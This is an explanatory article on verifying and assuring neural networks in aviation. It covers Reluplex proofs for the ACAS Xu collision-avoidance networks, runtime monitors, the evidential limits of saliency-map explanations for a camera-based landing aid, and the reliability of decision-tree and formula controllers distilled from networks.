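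The difficulty comes from the max(0, sum) step in each unit, known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. A unit is either active and passes its sum on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, can determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

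A network with one input x and two hidden units shows how to avoid most of them:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

Let x lie between −1 and 1. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, we search for an x that makes y greater than 1.5. Simple bounds do not settle the question, because a and b can each be as large as 1, which would allow y to reach 2. We then split the first unit into its cases.

- If it is active, x is at least 0 and a = x. Then −x is at most 0, so b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
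- If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and a = 0. Then −x is at least 0, so b = −x and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

y cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations, but one split was enough because each choice for the first unit also fixed the second. If the property were that y never exceeds 0.5, the active case would contain a counterexample, such as x = 0.8.

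Reluplex also tries to avoid splitting. It starts with provisional values that may contradict one another, then repairs them. Katz and colleagues use this same small network and look for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. (They say the output always equals the input, but under their equations this is true only when x is not negative.) All values start at zero. The procedure raises y to 0.5, which forces a to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so all the constraints are met and the search ends without a split. On the real networks, the program split a unit only after five repairs had failed to settle it, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

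Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a neural network is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every network.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The team tested ten properties. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
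| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous answer "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
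| Consistent advice in a particular region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 5.5 to 50 hours |

The failure after "weak left" was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 other failures are harder to judge. The networks tend to repeat their previous answer, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. That may well be right, but an assessor would want to see the reasons, because the team set the requirement aside after the networks had failed it.

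These results did not require anyone to find out what any hidden unit represents, because the properties concern distances, angles, speeds and the network's outputs, which have a meaning outside the network. The obstacle to obtaining the results was computing time.

A second difficulty is rounding, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers but computers store a limited number of digits. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Rounding can affect both the program that searches for the proof and the network as it runs on the aircraft. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed, checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and rebuilt their equations when it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result, so "proved" in the table needs that qualification.

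Proof programs can also contain ordinary bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how an annual contest deals with this. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. One set of problems contains only false properties, with counterexamples that are hard to find, so a program that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Certification would also require evidence that the proof program itself is reliable.

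### From one answer to a whole flight

A proof that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead establishes an open-loop property, which covers a single run of a single network. In flight, the drone turns, the relative positions of the aircraft change, and a second later the system runs again, often with a different network because the choice of network depends on the previous output. The drone could turn every time an intruder is straight ahead and still turn too late, or turn one way and then back. A closed-loop proof therefore has to cover the whole sequence of runs and the motion of both aircraft.

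Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that followed every instruction immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Their modified system rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before each run of a network, which made the number of possible inputs finite. They started from every possible near mid-air collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and traced back, second by second, the chains of positions and network outputs that could have led to it. The system can fail if any chain reaches back to a moment when the intruder was out of range, more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) away, and the rounded system is safe if none does.

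The search usually found a failure within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the failures on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but too late. In another, the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. In a longer encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran call this jump, which none of the ten open-loop properties addressed, a strong candidate for the root cause.

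They do not report running the same encounters with the original table, so it is unclear how many failures came from the compression and how many from the advice the networks copied.

They also proved the rounded system safe in all 3.7 million cases when the drone's speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, a check that took 32 minutes. But those speeds are roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, and the original networks had a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range. At one fixed pair of much lower speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder, the rounded system was also safe.

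Random simulation would have found some of these failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, they found about one collision in every 14 batches. Simulation never found a collision at drone speeds close to the highest at which the backward search found one. Their proofs apply only to the rounded system, but engineers could build the rounding into the product. The network would then behave like a large table again, with a finite list of inputs, which Bak and Tran suggest could be attractive for certification.

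### What proof tools can handle in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test for verification tools. The 2025 VNN-COMP competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of property and network, some of which had originally taken days to verify. Users of MathWorks' commercial engineering software can run the whole set from an example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

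The networks in the same competition ranged from 275 weights to 138 million. Many were convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) has extended the 2017 method to this type. Others were vision transformers, a newer type, but the organisers' versions had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty because the range of inputs that a proof must cover also matters. In the easiest problems for the network with 138 million weights, only one pixel could vary.

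Closed-loop tools work on much smaller systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 test problems, unchanged from the year before. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front, and the tools must prove that the cars don't collide within five seconds of the leading car slowing down. The starting speeds vary by less than 1%. Another problem, related to ACAS Xu, uses nine networks to advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network has three inputs and five layers of 20 units. Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

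### A monitor with the original table behind it

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, considered Katz's ten properties insufficient for certification, partly because nobody had linked them to the ACAS Xu standard. The table is part of that standard, so they used it as the specification and tried to prove that the same networks agree with it everywhere.

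The table's grid divides the possible inputs into boxes. The team passed a box if every output the network could produce inside it was also one of the table's outputs at the box's corners. A fast but approximate tool went through the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower tools, including Reluplex, ran for another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided.

For the boxes that failed, the team used the original table rather than trying to repair the networks. The aircraft carries a list of these boxes and the matching pieces of the table. Every second, a small conventional program checks which box the current situation falls in. If the box is on the list, the program takes the answer from the table. Otherwise, it uses the network. The list took up less than a megabyte for each of the three sets of networks the team tried. Pagetti (2023) puts the whole table at 4 gigabytes and the networks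 at 3 megabytes, so the combination still saves nearly all the memory.

This is a runtime monitor with a fallback. Most such monitors have to assess during operation whether an output looks wrong, but this one only looks up the box that contains the current measurements, because the proofs have already established where the network departs from the table. It cannot detect a bad sensor, however. If the measured distance to the intruder is wrong, the monitor looks up the wrong box, and the table would have given the wrong answer too.

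The design also makes checks of single answers more informative about whole flights. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same answer at every corner, so a network that passes must give that answer. In the rest, the network may give any of the corner answers, and a flight could differ slightly from one that follows the table. Apart from these borderline cases, whatever engineers know about flights with the table also holds for the hybrid, including any collisions that the table fails to prevent. The team planned simulations to compare the hybrid with the table because agreement with the standard might not be enough.

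The proofs cover only encounters at the same altitude, with the drone at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. The team argues that this is the worst case "most of the time", but a certification authority is likely to require a stronger claim. Covering the other speeds would mean checking about 37 million boxes instead of 304,000. If those boxes were equally hard to check, the slower tools would need eight to ten months on the same equipment, or less on more machines, which is a lot of computing but feasible. A later paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, applies reusable patterns of safety argument to ACAS Xu, with the planned ED-324 standard in mind.

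### The argument for guards

In their two-page position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that critical systems with learned parts should rely mainly on external checks. They distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and favor the second. They say that engineers need to test a critical system and also know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Because engineers cannot know this about a trained network, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating it as an untrusted black box and surrounding it with runtime monitors, which they call guards, in enough layers that no single failure causes an accident. They think attempts to make the network itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance.

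If a network fails once in 10,000 hours and its guard misses one failure in 100, an undetected failure occurs about once in a million hours. Engineers can measure the two rates separately, which takes far less testing than running the network and guard together for millions of hours. However, this calculation requires the guard to catch 99% of the failures that this particular network makes, and a guard that does well on failures invented by its developers may do worse on real ones.

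ACAS Xu supports Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion more than their premise. Damour and colleagues did need a guard, but they knew where to place it because they had proved that the network has a critical property in most boxes. They proved this although nobody knows how the network works in the sense Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. For a small network with five meaningful inputs, confidence in the learned part was attainable.

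Bloomfield and Rushby's case is stronger for large networks that process images, but good guards are also harder to build for those networks. They concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may also need to be a learned component, with a different design from the one it checks. Engineers would then have to show that the two seldom fail together, which is difficult for the same reason it is with redundant networks. In another paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by learned perception.

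### Why "there is a runway" is not a provable property

The ACAS Xu proofs worked because the requirements and the networks use the same quantities. An engineer can write "if the distance is below this and the angle is between these, the answer must be a turn" as a few inequalities, and a tool can check them without interpreting the hidden units. A tool can equally well check a network against a trusted reference such as the table. Such inequalities or references are available for many small controllers that receive measured positions and speeds.

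A network that finds runways in camera images instead receives brightness values, often more than 100,000 of them. Nobody can specify exactly which combinations of values show a runway, just as nobody can for a pedestrian in front of an emergency braking system, so even a fast proof tool has no inequalities to check.

Researchers mostly prove that image networks are robust around a given picture. They start from an image with a known label and show that the network's answer stays the same if each brightness value changes by up to, say, one step on a scale of 255. Such a proof covers a vast number of images, but nearly all of them look identical to the original, and it does not cover a picture of the same runway taken an hour later in the rain.

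One of the competition problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers trained a second network to generate these images from the aircraft's distance to the centreline, its heading error, and two extra numbers that vary the surroundings. They then joined the two networks so that the combined system takes four numbers instead of an image, and a tool can try to prove that the steering command stays within set limits for every position in a range. Any resulting proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network never learned to generate snow on the centreline, engineers need other evidence of what the steering network would do in those conditions.

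## A visual landing system and the evidence that explanations give

Because nobody can write "there is a runway" as a property for a proof tool, developers of camera systems rely on data, tests and monitors, and often add explanations. Daedalean, a Swiss company, took this approach with a landing aid for small aircraft. Daedalean and EASA ran two joint projects between 2019 and 2021, called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), and the first used the landing aid as its worked example. EASA described the first project's report as a major first step in defining learning assurance, though one based on certain assumptions and a specific use case. The second project used a system that detects other aircraft and examined explanation methods closely. A further project, with the US Federal Aviation Administration, produced *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General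 Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a detailed public account of the landing aid's design, data and flight tests.

### From a photograph to a glide path

A forward-facing camera takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second, and one network looks for runways in them. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, software crops the picture around it and shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network turns this image into six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended. Three are angles, and the last is the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the threshold, the near end of the runway.

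Conventional software then uses a formula to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the six numbers and the runway's width, which comes from a database. Without the width, a narrow runway nearby would look the same as a wide one far away. The software smooths the result with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy measurements with a model of the aircraft's motion, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the intended path, horizontally and vertically.

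This design lets a pilot check the network's output by eye. A display can draw the six numbers as lines over the camera image, and the pilot can see whether they lie on the runway's edges. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the lines match the edges and the database is right, the calculated position will be correct regardless of how the network found the lines. On one test flight the database had a slightly wrong runway width, and the system underestimated both distance and height. The check also requires a pilot to look at the lines, so it is not available on an aircraft without one.

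The flight tests took place in Florida in March 2021 and included 18 approaches. The system generally performed well, even on some runways that were not in its training data. On two approaches to one such runway, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system gave no guidance because its estimates were too uncertain. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

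### The W-shaped process and its guarantee

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. The CoDANN projects turned this into a W. In the first half, developers define the conditions of use, collect and label data, choose training methods and measures of success, train the network, and evaluate it on images not used in training. In the second half, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, measure its performance again, and check independently that they collected and used the data correctly.

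For the landing aid, Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports and more than 30,000 synthetic images. The team examined the largest errors and found that in some cases the human label was wrong and the network was right. Because the system was still being designed, the team used its validation images instead of collecting a final test set. Developers use validation images to choose between versions of a network, so results on them tend to be somewhat optimistic.

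The process is meant to lead to a generalisation bound, a limit on how much a network's average error on new images can differ from its average error on test images. For the landing aid, the bound on this gap is

gap = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where σ is the spread of the errors, n is the number of test images, and δ is the accepted chance that those images are misleading. The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, comes from the normal distribution. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error by the uncertainty that the network had reported for it. They assumed that σ was below 5, n was one million, and δ was about 1 in 120 million. This makes erf⁻¹ about 4.07 and the gap 0.029. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the average error was 0.284, so the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

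The million test images do not exist. For the example, the team assumed that they would give the same errors as its roughly 12,000 validation images. With n at 12,000, the gap is 0.26, nearly as large as the measured average. The team estimated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of filming runways from the air and that labeling them would take 20 annotators six weeks. Even a million images would give less certainty than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that each image is independent. The errors stay correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images, so a million images are equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, and the gap is about 0.12.

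The choice of runways matters more than any of this. The team left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were biased, probably for lack of training data. In one example from partway through training, the median error in the threshold distance was 1.6 pixels on held-back images from familiar approaches and 17.3 pixels on runways the network had never seen. About 68% of errors should fall within the uncertainty the network reports, but only 27% of the threshold errors on the unseen runways did. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways. A generalisation bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test images, so it doesn't cover types of runway missing from them.

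This kind of bound also does not explain why the network performs well, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. Bounds based on the network's structure can offer more insight, but they are weak. For one network with a measured accuracy of 65%, such a bound guaranteed only that the accuracy was above 5%.

### The monitor for unfamiliar images

The landing aid therefore needs a runtime monitor that rejects images unlike those the developers planned for. One part is simple, conventional software that checks brightness, contrast, sharpness and the aircraft's rough position. Another part uses four copies of the network, each trained from a different random start. It combines the uncertainty estimates from each copy with the disagreement between the copies, and rejects the image if the total is too high.

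At the setting the team chose, the monitor accepted 96.4% of real runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted contained a runway. The runways it wrongly rejected were hard to see, very distant or very close. However, all the unfamiliar images in this test were false detections with no runway, so it is unclear how well the monitor would reject an unfamiliar kind of runway. The low figure of 27% is a reason for doubt, since the monitor depends on the same reported uncertainty.

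### Methods for explaining the network

The second project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), surveyed methods that explain either a whole network or a single output.

| Method | What engineers do | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of filters | Display the first layer's weights as small images | Noisy patterns, a sign of too little training | Later layers have too many weights to view this way |
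| Generated images | Adjust random noise until it strongly activates part of the network | An irrelevant trigger, such as a brand logo on helicopters | Different settings give different images, and people may pick the clearest |
| Strongest examples | Find the real images that activate part of the network most | Extreme behaviour on known images | Ordinary testing should already find these errors |
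| Local approximation | Fit a simple model to the network's answers around one image | The areas that decided this answer | Holds only near that image |
| Saliency map | Mark the pixels that most influence one output | Reliance on the background | Some versions hardly depend on the network |

Cima and colleagues argue that learning assurance is an explanation of the whole system, because experts can follow the data, the training process and the mathematics. But learning assurance explains why the network's answers should usually be right, not how the network reaches them.

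They give the methods in the table the more limited role of looking for signs that the network uses its data in a way that doesn't fit the intended conditions. In one of their examples, a network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast, which may explain the error.

Balduzzi and colleagues made saliency maps for the landing aid by moving a blurred square of 8 by 8 pixels across the image and recording how much the estimated position changed at each point. The network was most sensitive to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon. The team then blurred either the whole runway or everything except the runway, and tracked the errors through one approach at each of three airfields. Blurring the runway almost always caused larger errors than blurring everything else. The team marked the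 exceptions, which lasted between 8 and 20 seconds, for further study.

### How a gradient becomes a heat map

Engineers can also compute a saliency map without altering the image. They take one output of the network, called g here, and calculate how quickly it would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter while the others stayed the same. This rate is the derivative of g with respect to that pixel, and the full set of rates is the gradient. For very small changes to the image,

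change in g ≈ w₁ × change in pixel 1 + w₂ × change in pixel 2 + …

where each w is a derivative. The map colours each pixel according to the size of its w. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out during training how each weight affects the error, can calculate all these derivatives in one pass. The landing aid's small image has 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, so there are 49,152 derivatives for every output.

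A network with two pixels shows the main limitation:

g = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + 0.5x₂

If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, the first term is 0.8 and g is 1.0. The derivatives are 2 for the first pixel and −0.5 for the second, so the map shows the first pixel as four times as important. If x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is still 0.4, then 2x₁ − x₂ is negative, the first term is zero, and g is 0.2. The first pixel's derivative is now zero, so the map shows it as irrelevant, although raising x₁ to 0.6 would make g five times as large. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as a missing runway marking.

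### Two tests of explanation methods

Many methods modify the gradient to get a clearer saliency map. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They took a network trained on a large collection of photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. After each stage they made new maps and compared them with the originals. They also ran the test on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

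A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that reflects learning should change greatly when the weights are randomised. Maps from the plain gradient did, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers the team randomised. In maps from two methods that multiply the gradient by the image, the signs of the values became unrelated to those in the original map almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages.

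In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a network, produced very similar pictures. An engineer who sees a runway neatly outlined in such a map therefore can't conclude that the network learned to recognise runways.

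*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the weight test as necessary for any explanation method. It is not sufficient, since a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would also change when they do. Some developers now apply the test to their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of its image model, designed to be easier to interpret, greatly changed the model's maps. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they help anyone find a fault.

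In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help reveal a network's reliance on spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. They added artificial cues to images and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. They then evaluated three types of explanation for a user who did not know which cue to look for: maps of important pixels, scores for how much a chosen concept matters, and lists of the most influential training images.

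All three were ineffective in this situation, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps of important pixels could also make a network appear to rely on a spurious cue when it did not. So an engineer could miss a real dependence or spend weeks investigating one that doesn't exist.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive, with a subtitle stating that some methods may be effective. It compares explanations from networks that rely on a spurious cue with explanations from networks that do not. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain useful information. But an assessor usually has one network and no clean version for comparison, and may not recognise the difference from a single set of maps.

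### What an explanation must offer as evidence

*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the University of York, treats interpretability as one way of providing assurance and sets out what developers may need to explain, when, and to whom. Developers who must account for accidents afterwards may need explanations of individual events, while those who cannot accept an accident may put more weight on predicting what the model will do. An accident is unacceptable for a landing aid on an aircraft with no pilot, so its safety case needs more than a plausible account of past landings.

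A safety case might use saliency maps to support the claim that the network depends only on features present at every approved runway. It must first link that claim to a specific hazard, such as the aircraft descending too early because the network has misjudged the distance. "The network looks at the runway" is too vague a claim, because it could be true whether or not that hazard exists.

The maps must also be faithful to what this particular network computes. Guided backpropagation does not meet this requirement. Blurring is better because it measures real changes in the network's output, although a blurred image may be unlike those the network was trained on.

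The claim covers the whole operational design domain, but a faithful map describes only one image. Maps from approaches at three airfields cannot support the claim for desert runways, which the team's data did not include. Developers would have to sample maps across all the approved conditions, as they would with tests, and probably use software to score them.

The maps should also be stable. Two camera images taken a sixth of a second apart look almost the same. If the network gives the same answer for both but the maps are very different, an assessor has no basis for choosing between the maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated saliency maps, so an assessor cannot assume the maps are stable.

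An assessor also needs to know how often the method misses a fault. Suppose one network in ten has a hidden dependence of this kind. If the method misses 80% of these and raises a false alarm for 20% of sound networks, it gives a clean result 80% of the time whether or not the network has the fault. A clean result then leaves the chance of a fault at one in ten. If the method missed only 14% of faults, with the same false alarm rate, a clean result would reduce the chance to about one in fifty.

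Developers could measure this rate by planting faults. They could train 20 networks to depend on a known cue, mix them with sound networks, and ask analysts to identify the faulty ones in a blind test. If the analysts found all 20, the result would support a miss rate below about 14% for similar faults, at 95% confidence.

Finally, the developers must decide in advance which result would count against the network. Balduzzi and colleagues partly did this by stating that blurring the runway should cause larger errors than blurring the background, but they did not say how many exceptions would amount to a failure. Without such a limit, developers can keep their claim and treat any unfavorable map as a matter for further study.

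### A network that depends on painted markings

Balduzzi and colleagues mention that a network meant for all kinds of runway might rely on markings that only some of them have. Many larger runways, for example, have two broad white blocks painted about 300 metres beyond the threshold to show pilots where to aim. If the network used these blocks to locate the threshold, it would place the threshold too far away at a small airfield without them. The error would be similar in every image, so the Kalman filter, which removes random noise, would not remove it.

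A saliency map for an image from a large airport might highlight the blocks. An engineer who knows that some runways lack them could suspect a problem. But the blocks are part of the runway, so someone checking only for reliance on the background would be reassured. Comparing the effects of blurring the runway and blurring the background would also give the expected result. If the network can use either the blocks or the stripes at the threshold, blurring one may change little, and the map may show neither as important. Even a clear map would not show how large the error is when the blocks are missing.

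Developers can measure that error with a targeted test set that compares results on approaches to runways with and without the blocks. They could also edit the blocks out of some photographs and leave everything else unchanged, which would isolate the cause, though the editing might leave traces that affect the network. For the real landing aid, such a test could show whether missing markings explain any of the increase from 1.6 to 17.3 pixels on unseen runways. The number of different runways matters more than the number of photographs, since 2,000 images of one airfield give little evidence about performance at another. The main drawback is that someone has to think of markings as a possible cause before anyone can build the test.

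The input monitor works without that suspicion, but it might not respond to a small runway on a clear day, because the image has normal brightness, contrast and sharpness. The four copies of the network learned from the same photographs, so they may all depend on the blocks and agree on the wrong answer. If they disagreed enough, the monitor would withhold guidance, which would prevent the error but not show its cause. Once the developers know the cause, they can take the simpler option of adding marking types to the runway database and restricting the system to runways with the blocks until they have retrained the network.

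### Explanations as a guide to testing

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that these requirements are too strict for how engineers use the methods. An engineer who sees a bright patch on the white blocks doesn't need to know the method's miss rate before ordering a test without the blocks. If the map was misleading, the developers lose some time, but if it was right, they find a fault that their general test set might have missed. Cima and colleagues similarly present the methods as tests for a mismatch between what the network uses and the intended conditions, and warn that applying them blindly can create false confidence.

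This is a good reason to use explanations during development. The safety case would then rest on the results of the targeted tests, with the maps included only to explain why those tests were chosen. But the maps help only when a person notices something suspicious in them, and the 2022 experiments suggest that this will not happen for many faults. Developers should therefore not cancel or shorten a planned test because the maps look clean, unless they have measured how often the method misses the kind of fault the test was meant to find.

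## Readable controllers in place of neural networks

Explanations of a network can mislead, so engineers might prefer a controller they can read directly. This could be a short program, a formula or a decision tree, which maps its inputs to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a distance is below 50 metres. These controllers are hard to train from scratch, so researchers often train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a simpler form, a process called distillation.

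### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented a distillation method called VIPER. It works as follows.

1. Engineers train a network by reinforcement learning. For each situation and action, they also need an estimate of the total reward that will follow.
2. They let the network perform the task and record each situation with the action it chose.
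3. They fit a decision tree to these records.
4. They let the tree perform the task. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never met, so they add these to the records, labelled with the action the network would have taken.
5. They fit a new tree to all the records, repeat the last two steps many times, and keep the best tree.

Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER gives each situation a weight:

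weight = reward expected if the network carries on − reward expected after the worst action

Suppose a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. If the pole is about to fall, the right push might lead to 150 more points and the wrong one to 5, so the weight is the difference, 145. If the pole is upright, the figures might be 150 and 148, so the weight is 2. When VIPER fits the tree, it therefore picks the first situation about 70 times as often as the second. The weighted method needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to get a perfect score at the video game Pong, while an unweighted version needed 7,967.

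| Task | Tree size | Tree's score | Network's score | What the team established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 (maximum) | 21 | How far the inputs can change before the action does, at five situations |
| Toy Pong, against a wall | 31 nodes | 250 (maximum) | 250 | The paddle never misses, after a repair |
| Cart and pole, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 (maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
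| Cart and pole, staying in place | 3 nodes | 200 (maximum) | No network used | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The toy Pong proof is the strongest, because it covers every starting position in the upper half of the screen and a range of speeds. The tree had only 31 nodes and had played 50 perfect games, but Z3, the solver the team used for the proof, found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network, which had 600 neurons according to a poster by Bastani and colleagues, did not make this mistake, though the team could not rule out others. Because the tree was readable, the team could use the counterexample to find where it chose badly, and they corrected it by adding one question at the top. Z3 then proved the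 repaired tree correct in under five seconds.

The cart-and-pole proofs are weaker. The first covers ten steps and uses a simplified version of the physics. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although both had perfect scores, so for the second proof the team had to distil a new tree from a conventional controller.

Trees were also faster to check than networks. Each of the five Pong checks took under three seconds for the tree. On a comparable network, Reluplex, the tool first used on the ACAS Xu networks, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the checks and gave no answer within an hour for the fifth. Tools for checking networks have improved greatly since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

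### What a person can read in 769 nodes

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that were easy to verify, but such trees can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can list the questions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but a person cannot work through its deep trees unaided. The list explains only one decision.

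In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled neural networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and rewrote them as plain step-by-step programs. They used the time a program takes to choose an action and the program's length as proxies for the effort of following one decision and of reading the whole program, respectively. Trees did better than networks on the first measure, but a small network could be shorter than a tree. No type of controller gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A small network was best for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree was best for Pong. They did not ask people to read any of the programs, so these results depend on how well time and length represent human effort.

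### Formulas that never settle

A formula of one line is about as readable as a controller can be. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested whether such formulas are also reliable. They used two simulated tasks. In one, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. In the other, a cart moves back and forth to swing up a pole and keep it upright. For each task they trained a deep network and distilled it into a network with a single layer of 10 or 25 neurons and into formulas. They then tuned the formulas to improve their scores. They also tested a pendulum formula that other researchers had published:

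motor command = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27

Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the speed of rotation. An engineer can see from the formula that, near upright, the controller correctly pushes against both the lean and the motion.

A simulator advances in small time steps, and the methods for calculating each step differ slightly. The team trained the controllers with one method and tested them with others that approximate the same physics. The table gives average pendulum scores, where closer to zero is better.

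| Controller | Training simulator | Different calculation, same time step |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Distilled formula, first tuning method | −165 | −659 |
| Distilled formula, second tuning method | −207 | −604 |

The team looked for the cause with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied the starting angle and speed and kept the starts that led to the worst runs. A second program then searched near each bad run for an exact loop, a motion that returns to its starting point and repeats forever, and tried to prove that the loop exists. The extended version of the paper lists about 120 proven loops for 11 pendulum formulas. In these loops, the pendulum keeps turning over and never balances.

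Most of the loops occur only outside the training simulator, but one formula has five loops inside it, in which the pendulum goes round about every 1.8 seconds. The published formula still has a loop when the time step is a thousandth of a second, where both methods of calculation are close to the real physics. This suggests that the formula has a real fault that did not show up in the training simulator. The search found no stable loops for the deep network on the pendulum. The network's worst 1,000-step run in the training simulator scored −426, compared with −9,870 for one of the formulas.

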